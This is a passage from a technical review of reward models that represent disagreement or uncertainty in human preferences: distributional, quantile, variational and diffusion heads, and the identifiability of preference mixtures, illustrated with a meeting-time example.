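Finally, the average must be of utilities, not of the parameters that produce them. Averaging the parameters gives the same result when utility is a weighted sum of known features, as in Choi and Kim's grids, but can give a different result when the reward function is non-linear in its parameters. For example, a model might have the user's preferred time as its only parameter and calculate utility from the distance between that time and the meeting. The table gives the mean utility of three meeting times under different versions of this model, again with a 60% chance that the user prefers 9:00 and a 40% chance that she prefers 17:00.

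| Utility of a meeting | 9:00 | 12:12 | 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance in hours | −25.6 | −15.4 | −38.4 |
| Minus the distance in hours | −3.2 | −3.8 | −4.8 |
| 1 within an hour of the preferred time, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

A model that averaged the parameter would set the preferred time to 12:12, choose a meeting at 12:12 in every row and predict a utility of 0, which means a perfect fit. In the first row, 12:12 is the best choice despite the two peaks, because one long distance is much worse than two moderate ones, but the true mean utility is −15.4, far below the prediction. In the other rows, both the prediction and the choice are wrong, and in the last row 12:12 is the worst of the three choices.

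Neural networks are non-linear in their parameters, so the same warning applies. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two units. This output is the absolute value of x whether the weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. Averaging these two settings gives weights of 0 and 0, and the network then outputs 0 for every x. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of their ensemble rather than its parameters, which avoids this problem.

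### Three sources of two peaks

The same two peaks can come from ignorance about one user, disagreement in a population, or conflict within one person. The mean is calculated the same way in all three cases, but further evidence affects each one differently.

When the assistant doesn't know one user's type, evidence about her can remove a peak. Suppose that evening types decline 80% of invitations to 9:00 meetings and morning types decline 20%. If the user declines one, the probability that she is a morning type falls from 60% to 27%. If she independently declines a second, it falls to about 9%. An observation equally likely for both types, such as her accepting a meeting at 13:00, wouldn't change the probability. Data about other people can improve the initial 60% but can't show which type she is. To form a starting belief about each new patient, Chajewska and colleagues propose fitting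 a distribution, possibly with several peaks for distinct groups of patients, to a database of earlier patients' utilities. The new patient's own answers then update that belief.

In a divided population, more data gives more precise estimates of each group's share and of where the peaks are, but both peaks remain. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give the example of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf normally holds fruit but is full, so the banana might knock something off. The top shelf has some space but is for cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but is for toys. If some people choose the top shelf and others the bottom, averaging the heights gives the middle shelf. Recording who gave each answer can separate the groups, as long as each person's preferences are consistent, but the groups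 will still disagree.

Whether the mean utility is enough for a population depends on whether everyone must get the same option. If 100 people have to attend one meeting, the total utility is −20 at 9:00 and 40 at 17:00, so the time with the higher mean also has the higher total. Using the total is a moral choice. If each person can have a separate meeting, the average utility is 0.4 when everyone gets 17:00 and 1 when each type gets its preferred time. Chajewska and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. Because there were many outcomes and patients differed, clinicians had often used one "universal" utility function, which led to a recommendation of prenatal testing for all women above 35. The recommendation was rarely suitable for all of them, because the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and women differ in how they weigh this against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

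Data from a single person can also have two peaks. Myers and colleagues mention a usually timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry. Sorting the data by driver would not separate the two patterns, but recording whether the driver was in a hurry could. If the model is also given that information when it predicts, each prediction can have a single peak. Averaging the two actions could be dangerous. If the driver would normally stay behind a slow lorry but would move into the next lane to overtake when in a hurry, the average position would be across the lane marking.

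The case is different when someone has two aims at once. A user may want a meeting at 9:00 so that she can finish work early, and at 17:00 so that she can sleep late. If she gives the first aim 60% of the weight and the second 40%, and the aims have the same utilities as the morning and evening types, her overall utilities are −0.2 for 9:00 and 0.4 for 17:00. These are the same numbers as before, but 60% is now a weight rather than a probability. There is no hidden type to discover, and a model that knew her weights would have a single peak for each time, at that time's overall utility. Evidence can still make the estimate of the weights more precise.

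She may also have no settled weights, as in the value conflicts that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. If asked repeatedly, she might pick 9:00 six times out of ten, but we could not infer from that how much sleep she would give up for a free afternoon. If she thinks it over and settles on a trade-off, the model can learn it from her later answers. Until then, there is no overall utility for the mean to estimate.

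## Models built to output a distribution

Designers can easily make a preference model output a distribution instead of a single score, usually with little loss of accuracy and sometimes with an improvement. It is harder to show that the distribution's spread and peaks correspond to anything about people.

### Means, variances and bins

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. Like Bradley–Terry training, it needs only comparisons. In one version, the network has two outputs for each option a, which give the mean μ(a) and the standard deviation σ(a) of a bell curve of utilities. The model treats a comparison as a contest between one random draw from a's curve and an independent draw from b's. The difference between the draws has mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)², so

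P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss is the logarithmic score.

For example, if replies A and B have means of 2 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of comparisons. Raising A's standard deviation to 1.5 lowers this to 74%. Training therefore tends to widen an option's curve when people judge it against many other options less consistently than the means alone would explain.

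The other version divides the utility scale into bins, and the network returns a probability for each. The chance that a beats b is the probability that a's draw lands in a higher bin, plus half the probability that both land in the same one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten bins, and added a small reward for spreading probability across them to make training more stable. They built all their models from the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, and gave the final layer one output for a score, two for a bell curve or ten for bins.

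To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, they adapted a statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / ( Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²] )

The first term is the variance of the means across options, and the last is the average variance within an option. r² is therefore the share of the variation in utility that the options account for, and the rest comes from hidden context. With the true means and variances of the two meeting times, r² would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 1.2), or about 0.07. It is this low because utility depends far more on the type of user than on the time.

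The first test used the artificial options numbered from 0 to 1, where hidden context matters only from 0.8 up. Both versions correctly returned wide distributions in that range, but the true distribution there has two peaks. Option 0.9, for example, has a utility of either 0 or 1.8. A bell curve with the right mean and variance is highest at a utility of 0.9, which that option never has.

The second test used the chatbot data labelled for helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture of the two. With the bell-curve head, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the mixture. With the binned head, the values were, in the same order, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both heads therefore detected more hidden context in the mixture, although no label showed which criterion applied. They also helped identify the prompts where this context mattered. For example, when a prompt asked for an encyclopedia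 article about tools for cutting down a stop sign, the bell-curve model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal, but also a wider curve.

The value of r² is hard to interpret on its own, since one head gives 0.53 for the mixture and the other gives 0.53 for harmlessness alone. The reward for spreading probability across bins may account for some of the difference between the heads. A designer with no cleaner dataset for comparison couldn't tell from an r² of 0.53 whether the data reflected two criteria.

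Whether context is hidden also depends on the input. Before the relabelling, the prompts indicated which criterion applied, because most harmlessness labels were for prompts written to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness labels were for ordinary requests.

Predicting a distribution instead of a single score barely changed accuracy on helpfulness, which was 68.2% with single scores, 68.4% with bell curves and 66.2% with bins. When the researchers ranked replies by their mean scores, the distributional models preferred the harmful reply in 30.5% and 32.1% of jailbreak cases, compared with 25.1% for single scores. The rate fell below 25.1% only when they ranked replies by a low quantile of the distribution.

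Both heads are limited by their assumption that the two draws are independent. In the meeting example, the people who like 9:00 are exactly those who don't like 17:00. Suppose a model with bins at −2, −1, 0 and 1 had the correct distribution for each time. Independent draws would favour 9:00 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and tie at 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With ties split evenly, the model would predict that 48% of people choose 9:00, when 60% actually do. Training would move the model away from the correct distributions to fit the choices better. It could fit them exactly by putting all the probability for 17:00 at 0, but it would then fail to represent the 40% of people who give 17:00 a 1.

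### Quantiles and ensembles

A model can learn a distribution more directly from ratings. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a language model with fixed parameters to turn a prompt and reply into a list of features. For each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, separate linear layers predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating, each with its own pinball loss. With quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the ideal outputs for the 9:00 meeting would be −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1. The jump from −2 to 1 shows the two peaks, and the five outputs average −0.2, the correct mean.

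A second network then uses only the prompt to set a weight for each attribute. The weights add up to one, and each quantile of the final distribution is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at the same level. Dorka trains this network on comparisons by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the mean of the final distribution.

Dorka's formula averages quantiles, which is different from mixing distributions, though Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution and argues that it can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks. Suppose everyone rates a reply 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal. A mixture would put half its probability at 0 and half at 1, whereas Dorka's formula puts all of it at 0.5. Averaging can preserve two peaks in the ratings for one attribute, but it removes this conflict between attributes. *Diffusion Reward Models* points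 out another weakness, that the predicted quantiles can cross, so the 30% quantile may be higher than the median.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better reply a higher score, the quantile model scored 91.2 and a Bradley–Terry model built on a language model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM, which also combines attributes with learned weights but predicts a single score for each attribute, scored 90.8. Most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry therefore seems to come from the attribute ratings and the weighting, with at most 0.4 points from the quantiles.

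Dorka's model is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't remove, whereas an ensemble mainly captures uncertainty that more data does remove. If each ensemble member learns from 20 comparisons between the meeting times, the share of people choosing 9:00 in its data will typically differ from 60% by about 11 percentage points. With 2,000 comparisons, the typical difference is about one point. The members then agree closely on a score gap of about 0.405, but this doesn't mean that users agree, since 40% of people still prefer 17:00.

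Ensembles have an advantage over the separate distributions described above. Each member scores every option, so the members' scores together form a rough joint distribution. If half the members rank A above B and half rank B above A, a planner has access to both rankings.

### Inferring the user

None of these designs can give different users different scores for the same option. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make this possible by using one more piece of information, namely which comparisons came from the same person. An encoder network takes a few of a user's comparisons and returns a bell curve over z, a short list of numbers that stands for whatever is distinctive about that user. A second network takes an option s together with a value of z and returns a score r(s, z). The Bradley–Terry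 model then applies to each value of z separately:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

where σ is again the logistic function. Averaging this probability over every possible z is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on the log of the average probability:

E[ log P(the user's choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate predictions when z comes from the encoder's curve q. The second term penalises the encoder according to how much q differs from p, the starting distribution shared by all users.

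In the meeting example, z could be a single number with a standard normal starting distribution, and the second network could give the morning type's utilities when z is below 0.25 and the evening type's when it is above. The model draws one z and uses it to score both times. About 60% of draws fall below 0.25 and give utilities of 1 for 9:00 and 0 for 17:00. The rest give −2 for 9:00 and 1 for 17:00. A normal distribution over z therefore produces two peaks in utility. Because both times share the same z, the model never pairs the morning type's 1 for 9:00 with the evening type's 1 for 17:00, as independent draws can. If the user says that she prefers 17:00, the encoder should shift the distribution of z toward higher values.

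Poddar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze where users preferred one of two goals, marked by colour. The standard Bradley–Terry model averaged the two preferences, and the agent trained on its scores headed for a wrong goal. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose half the users want the agent at the left end of a corridor, half want it at the right end, and everyone prefers positions nearer their own end. For any two positions, half the users prefer one and half the other, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal everywhere and the agent has no reason to go to either end. If 60% of users preferred the left end, the scores would rise steadily towards it, which matches another of their findings, that the standard model learns the majority's preference when there is one.

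The variational model recovered both goals, and an agent given an inferred z could reach whichever one the user wanted. Distributional preference learning didn't solve the problem. Its high variance correctly indicated disagreement, but Poddar and colleagues object that the method has no mechanism for recovering the separate reward functions. A wide distribution for each place in the maze doesn't show that the users who like one goal are the same users who dislike the other.

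They also tested the three methods on text, with simulated users. In one dataset the users ranked pets, and in two others they judged replies by different attributes, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how accurately each model, using the small language model GPT-2, predicted a user's choices.

| Method | Pets, disputed pairs only | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|---|
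| Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The construction of the data partly explains these differences. The researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed or were undecided. With two equally common types of user who disagree about every remaining pair, no model can do better than 50% without information about the user. The variational model received two to eight earlier choices by the same user, while the other two models received no information about the user. The experiment therefore shows that knowing who is judging can help a great deal, and that a network can infer this from a few answers. It doesn't show how the output forms compare when the models have the same information.

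The method tolerated errors in those earlier answers and still beat the alternatives when a quarter were reversed. In the simulated control tasks, asking the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance. But Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic datasets with diverse users as a key limitation.

The scores can also have very different scales for different values of z, which interferes with training one agent for all users. The paper's remedy is to replace each score with the average probability that this user would prefer the option to other options in the data. This average, in effect a Borda count for one type of user, makes the scales comparable but discards how strongly the user feels.

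*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a more basic failure, called posterior collapse, in which the scoring network learns to ignore z. The two types of user in the pets data separate clearly, but with more complex text, noisy feedback makes z unreliable. The scoring network can also fit the data fairly well from the prompt and reply alone. The training objective encourages collapse because its second term doesn't penalize an encoder that returns the starting distribution for everyone. A collapsed model gives every user the same scores, even though its architecture still includes a distribution over users.

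Designers can also train a model with a distribution and then not use it in evaluation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapted the variational model to general preference data. It sampled z during training but set its spread to zero for evaluation, "for consistency", so each user was again represented by a single point.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents a user as a distribution by turning each of their comparisons into a bell curve in a shared space of preferences and multiplying the curves together. The product is another bell curve, narrower than any of its factors. This is suitable when the comparisons are separate pieces of evidence about one consistent person, but less so when the person's preferences vary. If two comparisons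 give curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the product is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the combined estimate is more certain than either curve but centred on a position that neither comparison supports.

### Sampling by removing noise

*Diffusion Reward Models*, a preprint from September 2026, removes the restriction to bell curves, bins or quantiles by using diffusion, a technique also used to generate images. The model uses a frozen encoder of about 7.5 billion parameters from an existing reward model, FsfairX. The researchers removed FsfairX's scoring layer and trained a new output head of about 12 million parameters in its place.

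Training adds random noise to known ratings. If r₀ is the true rating and ε is standard normal noise, the noisy rating is

r_t = √ᾱ · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ᾱ is near 1 for light noise and near 0 for heavy noise. The head receives the noisy rating, the noise level and the encoder's summary of the prompt and reply. It learns by squared error to predict ε, which is equivalent to estimating the original rating.

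Squared error leads to the mean, but it can train a model to represent two peaks because the head learns a different mean for every noisy rating. For the 9:00 meeting, heavy noise hides the original rating almost completely, so the best estimate is close to the overall mean of −0.2. At ᾱ = 0.5, a noisy rating of 0.5 almost certainly came from a morning type, and the best estimate is 0.95. A noisy rating of −1 probably came from an evening type, and the best estimate is −1.74.

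To generate a rating, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Early steps move every draw towards the overall mean, and later steps move each draw towards the nearer peak. An ideal head with enough small steps would end near 1 in 60% of draws and near −2 in 40%. The model makes 32 draws by default, and the researchers average them when they need a single score.

One version of the model learned from 569,000 samples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Most samples have ratings for only some attributes, and the loss excludes the unrated ones. The other version learned from 273,000 preference pairs, for which the researchers had to invent target ratings.

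Each rated sample gives one target value per labelled attribute, so no single sample shows people disagreeing. The head can only learn about disagreement from similar replies that received different ratings. If the frozen encoder misses a real difference in quality between two replies, the head can learn a distribution with two peaks even though everyone would agree about each reply.

The sampling settings also raise doubt about whether the model's draws match the distribution of human ratings, because settings that rank replies well don't necessarily produce such draws. At each step, the model makes one noise prediction with the reply's summary and one without it, then multiplies the difference between them by a guidance factor. A factor of 1 would leave the learned prediction for that reply unchanged. The researchers chose 7, which exaggerates the reply's influence, because it gave the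 best benchmark results. On RewardBench v2, a newer version of the benchmark, the version trained on ratings scored 65.6 with a factor of 7 and 57.6 with a factor of 1. Using 50 steps instead of ten, which should follow the predictions more accurately, lowered the score to 51.3.

The preprint compares the model with others on six measures from five benchmarks. Of the models in the table below, URM returns a bell curve, while Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest in the comparison, returns a single score. The last column leaves out RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

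| Model | Output | Average of six measures | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One score per attribute, then combined | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Quantile model (8B, version 2) | Quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| FsfairX | Single score | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| URM | Mean and variance | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion model trained on ratings | Samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Single score | 76.9 | 76.0 |

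The researchers treat ArmoRM and the quantile model as baselines with the same data and underlying language model as the diffusion model, and attribute the diffusion model's lead to its output head. But its lead over the quantile model depends entirely on RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0 and the quantile model 61.1. Judging by their names, the models also appear to use slightly different versions of Llama. The comparison with FsfairX is informative because it uses the same encoder, although its training data is different. The model with the new head scored about two points higher on average, and less than one point higher when RMB is excluded.

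In 2026, Dorka's approach still had a small lead over ArmoRM, but both were far behind the best single-score model. The preprint acknowledges that its model doesn't match the strongest single-score models and that industrial reward models train on tens of millions of curated preferences. The amount and quality of data may well matter more for these benchmarks than the output form. They mostly test whether a model picks the better reply, so predicting the distribution correctly adds little to its score.

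The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for the one trained with FsfairX and 71.5 for the one trained with ArmoRM. The researchers averaged all the draws and attributes into one number before training, so the gain can't come from using the distribution's shape.

A more relevant test compared the draws with repeated human ratings of the same replies, on a scale from 0 to 4. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every reply. For correctness, the diffusion model was again closer on this measure, but the baseline was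 closer on the other two.

The draws also had several peaks more often when people disagreed. Several peaks appeared for 37.6% of replies whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The 37.6% is a high rate of apparent false alarms. About 43% of replies in the dataset had helpfulness ratings that differed by two or more points. If the test set has the same proportion, about 53% of replies with several peaks would have ratings that differed that much. Some of the apparent false alarms may be replies that would have divided a larger group of raters, and others may come from the encoder or the sampling settings.

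The preprint also illustrates its argument with 100 scores from each of three models for a single reply. The diffusion model's scores form several separate groups, and those of a language model that writes a critique before scoring form one narrow peak. ArmoRM's scores are all identical, as they would be for any reply, because it is deterministic. The figure shows that the diffusion head can produce several peaks, but not whether they are in the right places, because it doesn't include people's ratings of that reply. One example also can't show how often such peaks occur.

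### Peaks and joint distributions compared

A diffusion model trained on ratings samples scores for all 19 attributes of a reply together, so it can represent a link between, say, high helpfulness and low harmlessness. But it samples separately for each reply, so it can't show whether the people who like one reply dislike another. The table compares the designs on this point and on whether they can represent a distribution with two peaks.

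| Design | Output form | What the spread mainly reflects | Can it show two peaks? | Joint or marginal across options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning, bell curve | Mean and variance | Hidden context | No | Marginal |
| Distributional preference learning, bins | Probability of each bin | Hidden context | Yes | Marginal |
| Quantile model | Evenly spaced quantiles | Variation in ratings | Yes, but averaging attributes can hide conflicts between them | Marginal |
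| Ensemble | One score from each member | Limited data | Yes, if the members form separate groups | Joint |
| Variational preference learning | Distribution over z, with a score for each option given z | Differences between users at first, then uncertainty about one user | Yes, unless the scoring network ignores z | Joint, if all options share the same draw of z |
| Diffusion model | Samples | Variation in ratings, including differences the encoder misses | Yes | Marginal, though joint across one reply's attributes |

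## What the data cannot reveal, whatever output is chosen

A network with ten bins or a diffusion head can output a distribution with two peaks even if its training data contains no evidence of them. If several distributions fit the data equally well, the one the network outputs depends on the designers' other assumptions. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

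Suppose designers train the bell-curve version of distributional preference learning on comparisons between 9:00 and 17:00, and 60% of answers favour 9:00. The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two means divided by their combined standard deviation, and the data fixes this ratio at 0.253. A gap of 0.253 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 2.53 with a combined standard deviation of 10 both fit perfectly. The binned version can fit the same answers in even more ways, and its small reward for spreading probability across bins favours the flattest distributions that fit, whether users disagree or answer carelessly.

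### Two populations with the same answers

The 60% figure fits at least two populations. In a divided population, 60% of people are morning types who always choose 9:00, and 40% are evening types who always choose 17:00. In a uniform population, everyone has the same utilities, with a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.405 in favour of 9:00, so each person chooses 9:00 on 60% of occasions. If each person answers once, both populations produce the same data, so a model can't distinguish them, whatever its loss or output head.

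Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. A person's two answers always agree in the divided population, but agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in the uniform one. This works only if designers record which answers came from the same person and each person judges afresh each time. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which would make a uniform population look divided.

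Two answers from each person are not enough if the types are also inconsistent. Suppose morning types choose 9:00 90% of the time and evening types 15% of the time. The overall share is still 60%, and repeated answers agree 79% of the time. Two equally large camps that choose 9:00 about 97% and 23% of the time would give the same two figures. A third answer would help distinguish these cases, but the difference is small. About 43.9% of people would choose 9:00 all three times in the first case and 45.9% in the second, so designers would need several thousand respondents to detect the difference reliably.

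Asking more people the same question doesn't help distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. *Diffusion Reward Models* examines MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judge each pair of replies, and finds that annotators had opposite overall preferences for 46% of pairs. Such data gives a better estimate of the share of people who prefer each reply, but both populations would produce the same share.

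### Why rankings reveal more than comparisons

Comparisons of other options may not help either. Suppose the meeting could also be at 13:00 or 15:00, and everyone is indifferent between the three afternoon times. In each of the three pairs that include 9:00, 60% of people choose it, and in the other three pairs the split is 50–50. The 60% is still the only informative number, and adding more afternoon times wouldn't change that.

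Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that anonymous pairwise comparisons don't identify a mixture of two or more Plackett–Luce models, however many options there are. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, explain it as drawing balls from a bag. Each ball is an option with a weight, and its chance of being drawn next is its share of the weight left in the bag. The order of drawing is the ranking. In a mixture, each type of person has a different set of weights.

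This means that some mixtures are indistinguishable, as in the afternoon times example, but not necessarily all. With four options, pairwise comparisons give six shares, but a mixture of two types has seven unknowns: the size of one type and three score gaps for each type. With five options, there are ten shares and nine unknowns, so comparisons might be enough to identify most mixtures. Zhao and Xia mention earlier work by Oh and Shah in which pairwise comparisons are enough under some conditions on the data.

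A ranking contains several linked judgements by one person. The table shows where the inconsistent morning and evening types above would rank 9:00 among the four times if they followed the Plackett–Luce model. Morning types choose 9:00 over any afternoon time 90% of the time, and evening types do so 15% of the time.

| Position of 9:00 | Two types | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| First | 47% | 33% |
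| Second | 15% | 29% |
| Third | 8% | 23% |
| Last | 30% | 15% |

Both populations prefer 9:00 to any given afternoon time 60% of the time, but the population with two types ranks 9:00 first or last more often. The frequencies with which 9:00 takes each of the four positions give three independent numbers, which matches the three unknowns here: one type's share of the population and each type's score for 9:00. Rankings of three times would give only two.

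With k types, this example has 2k − 1 unknowns, so rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options can't determine them. Zhao and colleagues used the same special case, where all options but one are interchangeable, to prove that such rankings always leave some mixtures of k types unidentified. They also proved that rankings of four options are always enough to identify a mixture of two types. For more types, they proved a weaker guarantee called generic identifiability. It allows exceptions, but a mixture chosen at random has zero probability of being one. This guarantee covers two types with rankings of six options and up to six types with rankings of eight.

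These limits affect published conclusions. Zhao and colleagues discuss an analysis by Gormley and Murphy, who found four voting blocs in Irish election data with five candidates. Five candidates are too few to identify four blocs, and even the weaker guarantee requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore explain the votes equally well.

Zhao and Xia proved that two types are also identifiable without full rankings, from people's favourites in sets of two, three and four options. People who choose B from B, C and D either rank B first among A, B, C and D, or rank A first and B second. The share who rank A first and B second is therefore the share who choose B from those three options minus the share who choose B from all four. Each person can answer just once, as long as the people who see the different sets come from the same population.

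### Fitting types to rankings

Myers and colleagues applied these results to robots. In their model, each type m makes up a share α_m of the answers and gives an option ξ the score R_m(ξ), a weighted sum of known features such as the robot's speed. The probability of ranking K options in the order ξ₁, …, ξ_K is

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K) = Σ_m α_m ∏_i [ e^(R_m(ξ_i)) / Σ_{j≥i} e^(R_m(ξ_j)) ]

where the product runs over the positions in the ranking. They compute an approximate posterior over the shares and weights by random sampling, then ask for a ranking of the options that they expect to be most informative. The model doesn't need to know who gave each ranking, so the types can also be moods or tasks of a single person.

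They compared this two-type model with one that assumes a single type, using 15 simulated rankings of six options from each of 100 pairs of experts. The two-type model's error in estimating the experts' weights fell as rankings accumulated, while the single-type model's median error stayed roughly constant, partly because one set of weights can't match two different experts. Choosing informative sets of options instead of random ones reduced the data needed by about 35% in a simulated moon-landing game and 25% for recordings of a robot arm.

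They then tested the method with people. In the landing game, 24 participants ranked clips under an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction changed at random between rankings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model didn't receive it. After nine or ten rankings of informative sets, the model predicted further answers as well as it did after 15 rankings of random sets. In the robot study, where 13 pairs of participants ranked ways of putting a banana on a shelf, informative sets required about 10% fewer rankings.

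The studies show that people can give useful rankings and that a few are enough to fit a mixture. They don't test whether rankings work better than comparisons, because all the methods used rankings. The user studies measured how well the model predicted ten further rankings. A model with the wrong types can still predict these well if those types produce the same rankings as the right ones.

Designers must also set the number of types. Myers and colleagues simulated five types and fitted models with one, three, five and seven. Only the single-type model predicted significantly worse. This is reassuring for prediction, but it means predictive accuracy may not be enough to determine how many types there are. The rankings again had six options, while the general guarantee for five types requires eight. The types may be easier to identify when scores depend on only a few known features, but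 the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### The missing common scale

Even perfect knowledge of the types doesn't determine the mean utility, because error-free rankings, like comparisons, stay the same when all of one person's utilities are divided by the same positive number. Dividing the evening type's utilities by any number above two gives 9:00 the higher mean.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes rescaling a reward function as unproblematic because it doesn't change the preference ordering. That is true for one agent with a known reward function, but when different people's utilities are averaged, rescaling one person's utilities changes her influence on the result.

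People's inconsistency can provide the missing scale only if everyone's answers are equally noisy for a given difference in utility. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an evening type with a utility gap of 3 chooses 17:00 95% of the time, and one with a gap of 1 chooses it 73% of the time. But if an evening type with a gap of 3 answers in a hurry, she may choose 17:00 only 73% of the time. The model would then infer a gap of 1, in effect dividing her utilities by three. The mixture model of Myers and colleagues also relies on the assumption of equal noise.

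Even if the assumption holds, anonymous comparisons don't determine average utility. Suppose 70% of people favour 9:00 by 1.78 units of utility and choose it 86% of the time, while the other 30% favour 17:00 by 6 units and almost always choose it. About 60% of all answers then favour 9:00, as in the uniform population. But average utility is 0.55 higher for 17:00 here, and 0.405 higher for 9:00 in the uniform population. A designer who knows only the 60% figure therefore can't tell which option has the higher average utility.

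### Invented score targets

Diffusion training adds noise to known scores, but comparisons don't contain scores. For the version of its model trained on preference pairs, *Diffusion Reward Models* therefore invents target scores centred on zero with a margin of 1, so the preferred reply gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5.

If they did this with comparisons of the two meeting times, the target for 9:00 would be 0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in 40%. A head that learned these targets perfectly would output two peaks, even if everyone had the same utilities and the answers varied only because people were inconsistent. The margin would set the positions of the peaks, so a margin of 4 would move them to 2 and −2. Only the weight of the upper peak, which is the share of comparisons that the option wins, would come from the data. With more options, if every pair were compared equally often, ranking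 the options by their means would give the same order as the Borda count.

The actual training also applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the model's estimates of the noise-free scores. For a given average gap between two replies' estimates, this loss is lowest when the gap doesn't vary, so it discourages spread. The preprint shows how this loss relates to one based on the full distributions but states that the two aren't equivalent.

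The benchmark results suggest that the draws for each reply are close together. On RewardBench v2, averaging 32 draws instead of using one raised the preference-trained model's score only from 64.4 to 65.7, while the score of the version trained on ratings rose from 56.5 to 65.6. If the preference-trained model's draws often jumped between 0.5 and −0.5, a single draw would rank replies much less accurately than an average of 32.

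Neither a narrow spread nor two peaks at invented positions would show how much people disagree. The preprint compares draws with repeated human ratings only for the version trained on ratings.

### Preferences and irrationality

All the methods above assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational people are. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They assume the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so further observations can't help.

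Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour. A user who always chooses 17:00 could be an evening type who picks what she prefers, a morning type who always picks what she likes least, or someone with no preference who picks the later time out of habit.

An agent designed to help her can't avoid the risk by hedging. If it tosses a coin to pick a time, its expected loss is half the difference between her best and worst outcomes. If it favours either time, the expected loss is larger for a user who prefers the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

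Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the explanation that she is an evening type who picks what she prefers is about as simple as the explanation that she is a morning type who picks what she likes least. Some explanations that no one would accept are even simpler, such as a reward of zero for everything combined with a planner that just reproduces the behaviour. A realistic explanation is more complex because it must also separate preferences from biases.

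The argument is partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some languages. They argue that it holds in any reasonable language, but note that how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

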